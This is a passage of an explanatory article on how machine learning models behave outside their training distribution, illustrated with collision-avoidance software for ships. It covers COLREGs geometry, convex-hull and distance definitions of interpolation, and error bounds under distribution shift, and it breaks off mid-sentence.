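# How machine learning models handle situations they were not trained on: interpolation, extrapolation and failure outside the training distribution

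## How a ship's software learns to avoid collisions, and why it will meet new situations

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. In training, a computer tunes those numbers until the model's outputs match a finite set of examples. People then use the model on new cases, because a model that worked only on its training examples would be useless. Usually the new cases resemble those examples, and the outputs are about as good. When the new cases are different, the outputs may be slightly worse or badly wrong, and often nothing in the output shows which. Researchers call prediction among the training cases interpolation and prediction beyond them extrapolation, although they disagree about where the boundary lies.

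Collision avoidance at sea is a clear example of the problem. The geometry can be worked out by hand and the rules are public, but encounters vary without limit and a wrong turn can kill people.

### One encounter, worked by hand

Mariners call the vessel they are steering "own ship". Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another vessel, the target, is 6 nautical miles away to the north-east (bearing 045) and is heading west at 12 knots. Will they collide if neither changes course or speed?

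Put own ship at the origin, with east as the first coordinate and north as the second. The target's relative position is $r = (4.24, 4.24)$ miles. Its relative velocity is its own velocity minus own ship's: $v = (-12, 0) - (0, 12) = (-12, -12)$ knots. Seen from own ship's bridge, the target comes straight down the diagonal at about 17 knots. After a time $t$ the two vessels are $|r + vt|$ apart, and setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives the moment when they are nearest:

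$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |r + v \cdot \text{TCPA}|$$

CPA stands for closest point of approach, the point at which the vessels will be nearest if both hold course and speed. TCPA is the time until they reach that point, and DCPA is the distance between them when they do. Here $r \cdot v = -101.8$ and $|v|^2 = 288$, so TCPA is 0.354 hours, about 21 minutes, and DCPA is zero, which means the vessels are on course to collide. An officer with only a compass would suspect a collision because the bearing stays at 045 while the range falls.

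The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972, or COLREGs, settle who must move. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), from the US ocean agency, prints them beside the American inland rules. For two power-driven vessels in sight of each other there are three types of encounter:

- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side keeps out of the way, and avoids passing ahead of the other if it can.
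- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Vessels meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard, and so pass port side to port side.
- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side, keeps clear until it is well past.

In the worked encounter, the target is on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship is the give-way vessel and must take early and substantial action. The target is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. The target may act alone once own ship is clearly failing to give way, and it must act once own ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself.

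If own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, and we ignore the time the turn takes, the new DCPA is 1.55 miles and own ship passes safely behind the target. If the officer waits until six minutes remain, the range has fallen to 1.7 miles and the same turn gives a DCPA of only 0.44 miles. A real ship would pass closer because it takes time to turn.

### What the rules leave to the mariner

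All of that is arithmetic, but Rule 8 is harder to program because it gives no numbers. It calls for action in "ample time", large enough for the other vessel to notice, that leads to passing at a "safe distance". Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, a Swedish study of collision-avoidance algorithms, list what a safe distance depends on, including traffic density, nearby shallows, weather, the types of ship and how well the officer knows the area. They cite an analysis of 13 days of traffic off Norway in which, on average, ships began their avoiding manoeuvres 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point and passed about 1.2 kilometres apart. By those averages, the officer in the worked encounter should be about to act. But the times and distances varied widely, so the averages are a poor basis for a fixed threshold.

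The vagueness is useful and may be deliberate. Rule 2 holds mariners to "the ordinary practice of seamen" and lets them depart from the rules when special circumstances make it necessary to avoid immediate danger. *Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship* (2022) describes officers who also deviate to save time, or as a courtesy to a less manoeuvrable ship. Software that expects other vessels to follow the steering rules exactly will sometimes mispredict what they do.

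Under the voluntary code in effect since July 2026, autonomous ships must still comply with the mandatory instruments of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

### Copying mariners

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. One way to learn a policy is to copy people, which researchers call imitation learning. The training data comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio.

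Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JaxNaviSim*, built a simulator and a training set from about 141 million AIS records of more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. They fill in each track at ten-second steps and treat the change in position and heading from one step to the next as the action that the crew chose. The policy's input is the recent motion of own ship and of up to ten neighbours within one nautical mile, plus the destination. Training adjusts the policy until its output matches what the recorded ship did next. (One mile suits a crowded anchorage. In the worked encounter, such a policy would get its first data on the target about three and a half minutes before impact.)

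A well-known weakness of copying is that the policy's own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations, even if the outside world doesn't change. A small steering error puts the ship slightly off any recorded track, where the policy has fewer examples to go on and errs a little more. An hour's passage contains 360 steering decisions, so these errors can build up.

The choice of training examples also matters. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) describes an earlier project that trained a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, on avoidance decisions from successful encounters. This selects good examples but leaves out encounters in which something had already gone wrong. Weber and colleagues object more broadly that AIS tracks record what ships did, but not the weather, the visibility, the radio conversations or the small craft that carry no transmitter.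 A turn that looks like a response to one vessel may have been a response to a sailing boat missing from the data. Some of the recorded behaviour also breaks the rules.

### Practising in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by steering a simulated ship instead of copying a mariner. A formula gives each step a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward.

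Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation*, give a fully specified case, set in the Indian Ocean. Nine numbers describe own ship, its destination and the current. A grid of 64 by 64 cells marks the position, speed and course of the vessels around it. The policy chooses a change of heading and a speed. The reward pays for progress towards the destination and subtracts fuel use and a risk term, to which each other vessel contributes

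$$\text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\text{DCPA}}{d_{\text{safe}}}, 0, 1\right) \cdot \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{|\text{TCPA}|}{15 \text{ min}}, 0, 1\right)$$

Here "clip" limits a value to the range 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is half a mile for two ships 200 metres long and 30 metres wide. The formula then averages over the other vessels.

In the worked encounter, DCPA is zero, so the left factor is 1, but TCPA is 21 minutes, so the right factor and the penalty are both 0. With six minutes left and no turn, the penalty is 0.6. A 30-degree turn at that point cuts it to about 0.08. The policy can still learn to act early, because reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over the voyage. But the risk term is no better for passing at a mile and a half than at half a mile, so it does not favour the wider pass, which requires a longer detour. It also treats turns to starboard and port the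 same.

Other designers write the COLREGs into the reward. *Sim2Sea* (2026), a study of navigation in congested waters, includes a comparison system that earns a fixed bonus for each rule-compliant action. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses a reward with seven components, one of which penalises breaches of a formal version of the rules. Its policy receives eleven numbers describing its own ship, the goal and one other vessel, so it has no information about any further vessels.

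Unlike AIS records, a simulator can provide as many near-collisions as its designer wants, but someone has to decide what happens in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues add synthetic tracks to their traffic, using a generative model that is itself trained to mimic recorded tracks. In the standard single-ship task, Pham and colleagues have surrounding ships replay their recorded movements, so a vessel that once gave way to the real ship makes the same turn even if the simulated ship has gone elsewhere. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) acknowledges that handcrafted scenarios may lack the diversity of real traffic.

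### Software that does not learn its manoeuvres

Many systems on real vessels use hand-written rules or optimisation instead of either method. In optimisation, the software simulates candidate manoeuvres with a model of the ship's motion and picks the one that scores best. Renton and Rajabally (2017) describe an early example, the MAXCMAS project, whose developers turned the COLREGs into machine-executable form and tested the result on bridge simulators and an unmanned vessel. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) reviewed 48 publications from 2015 to 2020. Most used a CPA threshold to trigger action, optimisation of this kind was the most common approach, and deep learning was rare. *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos, 2022) found that research on learned methods was growing fast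 and that reinforcement learning was the dominant method. Commercial suppliers seldom publish their algorithms, so it is harder to know what they use.

Hand-written software can also fail in situations its programmers did not foresee. The ship model in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* follows explicit traffic rules and learns nothing from data, yet it collided in 3 to 4 percent of 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. An engineer can read the rule that failed in such a model, but a trained policy usually has no such rule, and the best guide to its behaviour is how the new situation relates to the training data.

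### Training distribution, support and shift

Training data are the examples the training algorithm uses, and test data are examples the developers hold back to measure the result. Pham and colleagues trained on data from January to September 2024 and tested on data from October to December, separately for each of eight regions. Their scores therefore measure how well a policy handles later traffic in the ​region it was trained on, but not how well it would handle a strait absent from its training data.

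The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different situations occur in the process that produced the training data. In the Singapore Strait, a container ship in a traffic lane is common, a drifting yacht is rare and an iceberg is impossible. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from that same process and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a non-zero chance of occurring, which here includes the yacht but not the iceberg. Even inside the support, a model may handle a rare situation poorly, because one that appears once in a million training examples may hardly affect the model's parameters.

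The joint distribution of the input $x$ and the correct answer $y$ factors into $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The first factor describes how often each input occurs, the second describes which answer is correct for it, and either can change.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a ship using the Singapore policy in the open North Atlantic would meet higher speeds, longer ranges and fewer nearby ships. The correct action in any given encounter does not change, but encounters that used to be rare become the usual ones.

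In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the worked encounter, scaled down, takes place on a river, with own ship heading upstream and the target crossing from starboard. Under the international rules, own ship gives way. On rivers where the American inland version of Rule 15 applies, the crossing vessel must keep clear of traffic moving up or down the river, so the roles reverse even though the geometry is the same. Fog has a similar effect, because the stand-on role exists only between vessels in sight of one another. Under Rule 19, any vessel that detects a developing close-quarters situation by radar alone must take avoiding action.

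Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on what the input contains. If visibility is one of the inputs, fog is a new value of $x$. If the designer left it out, as anyone using only AIS data must, the policy receives the same input in clear weather and in fog, even though the correct action differs. Weber and colleagues describe a subtler case. The COLREGs are based on a ship's heading and its speed through the water, whereas many algorithms use course and speed over the ground. In a strong current, a head-on meeting can then look like a crossing. A policy trained in still water would apply the wrong rule, even though its inputs would look ordinary.

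### Why new situations are certain to come

A target can be described by four numbers: range, bearing, course and speed. Dividing each into ten bins gives $10^4$ possible cells for one target and $10^{12}$ for three, or about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ if the order of the targets is ignored. Even if each of the 141 million Singapore records showed a different three-target situation, which is far from true, they would cover fewer than one cell in a thousand. The count also leaves out own ship's speed, water depth and weather, each of which would multiply it further.

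Test suites are even smaller. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports trials of a commercial navigation system on 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, a ship classification society. The testers added random encounters and dense traffic from AIS data, presumably because 55 scenarios are so few.

The count of $10^{11}$ situations overstates the difficulty. No human officer has met that many either. In most cells the ships pass miles apart, and neighbouring cells usually call for the same action, so a model that has learned the pattern doesn't need an example from each one. But the correct action can change abruptly. A vessel closing from 110 degrees off own ship's starboard bow is crossing, and own ship must give way, whereas a vessel closing from 115 degrees is overtaking and must itself give way. Ten bins of bearing are each 36 degrees wide, so both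 cases fall into the same bin. The correct action also depends on how the encounter began, because an overtaking vessel must still give way after it has drawn level and looks like a crossing one. A model therefore can't tell from a single snapshot who gives way, and Weber and colleagues found that the algorithms they tried had no memory of how an encounter began.

The examples also include few dangerous encounters, where they matter most, because competent officers act early and most recorded encounters end before they become dangerous. Burmeister and Constapel split an encounter into stages, from no risk, through the duty to give way, to the last-minute and last-second manoeuvres of the stand-on vessel. Most of the algorithms they reviewed covered nothing beyond the duty to give way. Even when a ship does make a last-minute turn, the record may not show it. The Singapore data have one position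 about every three minutes, and in that time the ships in the worked encounter get 0.85 miles closer to each other. Drawing straight lines between those positions can hide an emergency turn.

The software will therefore meet new situations, but some kinds may be more harmful than others. A familiar speed and a familiar bearing may occur together for the first time. A speed may exceed anything in the data, or a fourth ship may appear where training had three. The other vessel may break the rules, or the rules may differ. Models can also fail without novelty. The policies of Pham and colleagues reached most of their destinations but collided in 20 to 45 percent of test episodes in the same anchorages where they had trained. The evidence therefore has to show which kinds of novelty break a model that otherwise works, and whether it then passes a little too close or turns the wrong way.

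## What counts as interpolation and what as extrapolation

With a single input the distinction is easy. Suppose a model predicts a ship's stopping distance from its speed, and its training data are trials at speeds from 5 to 20 knots. A prediction for 12 knots is interpolation, and a prediction for 30 knots is extrapolation. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, applies the same idea to any two training inputs $x_-$ and $x_+$, each of which may be a long list of numbers. The points

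$$x(s) = (1-s)\,x_- + s\,x_+$$

form a straight line through both. Predictions for $s$ between 0 and 1 are interpolation, and the rest are extrapolation.

Even with one input, a value can lie between training points and still be far from all of them. If the crew ran trials only at 5 to 8 knots and at 18 to 20 knots, a speed of 12 knots is 4 knots from the nearest trial.

Researchers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data exactly. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) analyses algorithms that do this. One of them, minimum-norm interpolation, picks the smallest function, by some chosen measure of size, that passes through every training point. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn against confusing this "interpolation regime", where the training error is zero,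 with the geometric idea. In the geometric sense, a prediction for 12 knots is interpolation even if it comes from a straight line that misses every stopping trial, and a prediction for 30 knots is extrapolation even if it comes from a curve that passes through all of them.

### The convex hull

With several inputs, the usual definition of "among the training points" is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, which gives a way to test for membership. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, write the test as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Given training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a new point $z$, the solver looks for weights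 $y_1, \dots, y_n$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i = z, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n y_i = 1, \qquad y_i \ge 0.$$

If such weights exist, $z$ is inside the hull; otherwise, it is outside. The solver can check this without computing the hull's shape, which would be far harder in many dimensions.

Suppose a policy has trained on three encounters, described by the target's speed in knots and its range in miles: (8, 2), (20, 2) and (14, 8). A new target at 14 knots and 4 miles is inside the convex hull, with a weight of one third on each encounter. A target at 20 knots and 4 miles is outside, because it would need a negative weight on the first encounter (the weights are −1/6, 5/6 and 1/3). Its speed and range are each within the limits of the training data, and only the combination is new. The simplest method that Zhu and Burer (2025) compare in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*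 checks each input against its own minimum and maximum, so it would accept this target.

Barbiero and colleagues found that classifiers were somewhat less accurate outside the hull than inside it. They trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public data sets with between 2 and 3,758 inputs, and scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for support vector machines, and 0.88 and 0.82 for random forests.

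### How many examples it takes to surround a new point

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the hull is of little use for modern models because new inputs almost never fall inside it. They start from a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi about $N$ points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As they state it, when $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. This threshold is about 5 points for $d = 12$ and about $10^{13}$ for $d = 100$.

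Five points can't be enough in twelve dimensions, because they span only a flat four-dimensional sheet, and enclosing any volume takes at least 13 points. A formula for the limit of large $d$ may well fail at 12, but the more serious problem is that a threshold near $2^{d/2}$ gives the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. That happens long before a typical new point is likely to fall inside, because a large sample has many chances for it to happen once.

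*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the hull needs about $(d/2x)^{d/2}$ points to fill a share $e^{-x}$ of the ball. A new point has an even chance of falling inside the hull when $x$ is 0.69. This result is also a limit for large $d$, so the figures below are only orders of magnitude.

| Inputs ($d$) | Threshold as Balestriero and colleagues state it | Points for an even chance, from Bonnet and colleagues |
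|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | $4 \times 10^5$ |
| 40 | $3 \times 10^4$ | $10^{29}$ |
| 100 | $10^{13}$ | $10^{93}$ |

The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues. The required number also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the inputs vary independently, each symmetrically within fixed limits, it grows like $c^d$ for some constant $c$, which is slower than for the ball but still exponential.

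The single-target policy in the falsification-driven study has eleven inputs, which puts it close to the first row of the table. With several hundred thousand independent, evenly spread encounters, a typical new encounter would fall inside the hull. The Singapore Strait data have far more records than that, but they are not independent, because consecutive positions of the same ship describe nearly the same situation. The number of encounters needed rises steeply with more traffic. Ten neighbouring ships with four numbers each make 40 inputs, which would require $10^{29}$ encounters, and no data set will ever have that many.

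Rare encounters are harder to surround than typical ones. The difficulty depends on a point's half-space depth $q$, the smallest share of the distribution that lies on one side of any flat plane through the point. Pafis (2026), in *Cramér transform, half-space depth and threshold phenomena for convex bodies*, uses a bound by Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser. It places the number of independent samples needed for an even chance of surrounding the point between $1/(2q)$ and $(3d+1)/q$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Suppose one encounter in a million has a target at least as fast as the one now approaching, and no other cut gives a smaller share. With 12 inputs, the designers would then need between 500,000 and 37 million independent encounters. The 30,000 ships in the Singapore data would supply only 300,000 if each contributed ten.

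The convex hull is an impractical test of interpolation for a policy that steers by camera. An image consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and with only 100, the training sample needed for new inputs to fall inside the hull already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The reinforcement-learning policy of Zhang and colleagues uses no camera but has the same problem, because its traffic grid alone has 4,096 cells.

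### The tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and those results don't depend on the theorem. They varied the number of inputs per image by keeping only a patch from the middle or by shrinking the whole image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of inputs rose, and it was negligible well before they reached the full image.

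A network classifies images using features it computes from the pixels, and in one test most new images fell outside the hull in these learned features too. The test ran the images through ResNet18, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet that turns each image into 512 features, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of those features at random. With 10 features, 90 to 95 percent of test images were inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14 percent for MNIST, 1 percent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. A point outside the hull in 30 of the features is also outside it in all 512, so using the full set could not raise these shares.

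Another objection is that images vary in only a few ways, such as pose and lighting, so the true number of dimensions is small. Simulations in "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" show that this doesn't guarantee that new points will fall inside the convex hull of the training data. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it didn't change how many training points were needed for a new point to have a given chance of falling inside the hull. But when the data lay along a single curve that bent through all the dimensions, the number needed rose exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though one number was enough to locate a point on the curve.

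Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are extrapolating, often very well, and that the field needs a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. Their title makes a sweeping claim about learning, but their evidence is mostly about whether new data falls inside the convex hull of the training data.

### Outside the hull, but how far?

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, both in pixel space and in the 64 final features of a trained network. In pixel space, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, whose diameter is 13,621, and two training images were on average 4,838 apart. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels at random, the distances to the hull became orders of magnitude larger, so the real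 test images are fairly near it. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from going beyond the scope of the training set altogether, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs is given a handwritten digit and confidently labels it a cat.

*Everything all at once* (2025), a study of pesticide exposure, describes a similar measure, the fraction of a planned change that lies outside the hull. If the training data only include speeds up to 20 knots and a ship's speed increases from 15 to 25 knots, half of the change is outside the hull.

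Distance matters because the training data do not determine what a model does beyond them. A classifier divides its input space into regions, one or more for each class, and the boundaries between these regions continue outside the hull. Yousefzadeh trained small networks on two classes of points in a plane. A network with 30 neurons was just large enough to separate the classes perfectly. Three training procedures produced three networks that did so, but their boundaries differed slightly inside the hull and could take different shapes outside it. Larger networks had still more separate boundaries, both inside and outside the hull. Similarly, two ship policies could agree on every recorded encounter but turn the ship in opposite directions in a new one.

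### Does a network interpolate in a space of its own?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The reply begins with two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity. Each responds most strongly at a different value of that quantity and more weakly on either side. As the quantity moves from one training value to another, the pair of responses traces a curve. The convex hull of the two training points is the straight line between them, so the points along the curve are outside it, even though the quantity stays between its two training values.

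Bonnasse-Gahot then looked for such hidden quantities in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of that layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to work as well from the reconstruction as from the original. In these small spaces, nearly all test images were inside the hull, while with 16 numbers about half were.

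That apparent interpolation may be a by-product of the compression. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can create this appearance. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others, and flattened them to two dimensions with eight standard methods. The flattening lost this property and made the corners look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs, but it does not show that the hull in that space is the right boundary between interpolation and extrapolation.

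Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, in the 16-number space, an image's distance from the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull. The effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and data sets. Distance also mattered among the original 128 neurons, so this result does not depend on the compression. The simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not fit this pattern under some measures of distance. Bonnasse-Gahot connects the result to what François Chollet calls local generalisation, in which a model works near its training examples and gets worse with distance, with no sudden drop at the edge of the hull.

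*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right. Most predictions are extrapolation by the convex hull definition, but they are close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional surface where the data lie, and networks probably do badly beyond that surface. This seems fair, since neither side offers evidence that networks work well on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

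### Inside the hull and far from every example

A point can also be inside the convex hull but far from the training data. Suppose a training set contains targets at every bearing, all 4 to 6 miles away. Plotted on a chart with own ship at the centre, they form a ring, and the hull includes the empty space inside it. If a target then appears a quarter of a mile dead ahead, its position is a weighted average of a target 5 miles ahead (weight 0.525) and another 5 miles astern (weight 0.475), so the policy is interpolating by the hull definition. But the nearest training example is 3.75 miles from the new target, and the right response to a ship 5 miles ahead or astern is not a useful guide for avoiding one at a quarter of a mile.

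If the designer describes the target by range and bearing instead of by its position on the chart, the same encounter becomes extrapolation, because its range of 0.25 miles is below the training minimum of 4. Whether the encounter falls inside the hull therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Much of the disagreement between Bonnasse-Gahot and Balestriero and colleagues is also about this choice.

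*Everything all at once* acknowledges that regions inside the hull may have little or no data, but treats predictions there as usually more acceptable than predictions outside it. That may be reasonable when the predicted quantity changes smoothly and the gaps are small. It would be a bad rule for ships, because the close encounters missing from the data are the most dangerous ones.

### Density and distance

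*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) instead defines interpolation by density, as prediction in regions where the training distribution supplies enough data. By this definition, the hole in the ring is extrapolation, and so are some cases that are neither out-of-distribution nor outside the support. The paper considers extreme events that come from the same distribution as the training data. Each is improbable, but some are bound to happen eventually. A near-collision in the Singapore Strait is one example. A policy trained on nine months of the strait's traffic may have to extrapolate when one occurs, although nothing about the strait has changed.

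This also makes the support a poor boundary in practice. Pafis proves that, for points spread evenly over any convex region, surrounding some places no more than halfway from the centre to the edge requires a sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These places are all well inside the support.

Density is hard to estimate when there are many inputs, so engineers often measure distance in a space of features. The distance to the nearest training example, as in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment, is one option. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the features vary together:

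$$D^2 = (f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

Here $f$ is the new point's features, $\mu$ is the average of the features over the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) shows that common uncertainty formulas for linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks all have this form, apart from a constant that the user must calibrate.

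Suppose that ship length and speed have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A ship that is 1.5 standard deviations longer and 1.5 standard deviations faster than average has a $D$ of 1.6. One that is just as long but 1.5 standard deviations slower than average has a $D$ of 4.7. Its length and speed are each as ordinary as the first ship's, but the combination is unusual, so $D$ is larger. However, $D$ treats the data as a single oval cloud, so it fails on the ring, where the average position is own ship's position and a target about to hit own ship would have a $D$ near zero.

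*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses features that come from the network's own learning process. An input's tangent features record how much the output would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same adjustments affect both. On this view, extrapolation fails when a new input depends on combinations of parameters that the training data never exercised. In one experiment, the digits a network had seen in training formed separate clusters in this space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. In another, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on printed ones, and it was more accurate where the tangent features of the printed and handwritten digits were more alike.

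The choice of measure matters more when software searches for the best action, as many collision-avoidance systems do. If the search uses a learned ship model, it may choose a manoeuvre far from the training data because the model overestimates how well it would work. Zhu and Burer study this problem in general and compare ways to keep the search near the training data. These include the hull, a hull with a margin around it, and an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly and flags points that only a few splits separate from the rest. Their own method applies the hull to inputs and outputs together, so it can reject an input that resembles the training data if the model's prediction for it does not fit the recorded results. On test problems with known answers, their method usually gave smaller prediction errors than the others.

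None of these measures can detect that the correct answer for an input has changed since training. The hull, density and distance depend only on the inputs, and Zhu and Burer's method compares the prediction with answers from the training data. On a river where the inland rules reverse the ships' roles, the encounter may fall in the densest part of the training data, and the policy will still turn the wrong ship.

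## What theory can and cannot guarantee beyond the training data

When new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, statistics offers a strong guarantee. Suppose developers finish a policy and then test it on $m$ independent encounters from the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the measured error rate within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

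of the true error rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 encounters and 95 percent certainty the margin is 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the policy is. Similar guarantees exist for the error on the training examples themselves, but their margins are wider, because the algorithm picked the policy for doing well on those examples.

All of this depends on the assumption that the training and test data come from the same fixed distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) say in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most research in the field makes this assumption. A test in the Singapore Strait therefore gives no margin of error for the North Atlantic. Even in the strait, the guarantee covers only average performance. A policy that errs in one encounter in a thousand passes easily, even if its errors occur in the encounters closest to a collision.

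### Why data cannot fix a function where there are no data

Suppose a ship's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed and is 0.25 nautical miles at 10 knots. At $v$ knots the ship then needs $0.0025v^2$ nautical miles to stop, which is 1.0 nautical mile at 20 knots. The crew has run trials at every speed up to 10 knots and none above it.

A model that fits these trials perfectly can still predict anything at 20 knots. Adding $0.01(v-10)^2$ to the true curve only above 10 knots gives 2.0 miles at 20 knots, and subtracting half as much gives 0.5. All three curves agree on every trial, and more trials below 10 knots would not distinguish them. Engelke and colleagues make the general point that regions without data supply no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs a further assumption.

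Some assumptions about the true function help with extrapolation much more than others. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) measure this with extrapolation uncertainty, which is the most that two functions allowed by an assumption can differ at a distance $\delta$ beyond the training range if they agree everywhere within it. It is zero for straight lines, infinite for increasing functions, and $2L\delta$ for functions whose slope stays between $-L$ and $L$.

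In the stopping example, the steepest slope up to 20 knots is 0.1 miles per knot. Someone who knew only that limit could conclude only that the stopping distance at 20 knots is between −0.75 and 1.25 miles, a spread of 2 miles. If they also knew that stopping distance rises with speed, they could raise the lower end to 0.25 miles.

A narrower range is not necessarily better. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Pfister and Bühlmann, who assume that some derivative of the function stays within the limits it had in the training data. The trials are consistent with this assumption for both the slope and the second derivative, but the choice changes the answer at 20 knots. The slope ran from 0 to 0.05 miles per knot in the trials, and keeping it within those limits gives an answer between 0.25 and 0.75 miles, a range that excludes the true value. The second derivative is constant, so applying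 the assumption to it gives exactly 1.0 miles.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known guarantee for a changed distribution. It covers classifiers that choose between two answers, such as "turn" and "hold course". The source $S$ is the distribution that supplied the training data, and the target $T$ is the one in which the classifier will work. For every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

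$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the classifier's error rate in the new distribution. The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate in the old one, which an ordinary test measures. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ depends on how often two classifiers can disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|.$$

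It is large if some pair of classifiers mostly agrees on the old inputs but often disagrees on the new ones. Finally, $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the single classifier for which that sum is smallest.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. In the new distribution, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the one in the old distribution by at most half the divergence. In the old distribution, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates.

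The divergence term can make the bound very loose, because it depends on the pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two distributions. Suppose a policy errs in 2 percent of Singapore encounters, and 30 percent of North Atlantic encounters involve targets faster than any in the strait. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that agree throughout the strait and disagree on all the fast targets, half the divergence is at least 0.30. The bound on the policy's error is then at least 32 percent, even if the policy handles fast targets perfectly. If the two distributions do not overlap and the class is flexible enough, half the divergence reaches 1, and the bound is at least 100 percent, which any policy satisfies.

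In its favour, the divergence needs only inputs, without correct answers. An engineer can estimate a close relative of it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones: the better this works, the larger the divergence. But an estimate from $m'$ inputs of each kind adds a correction of

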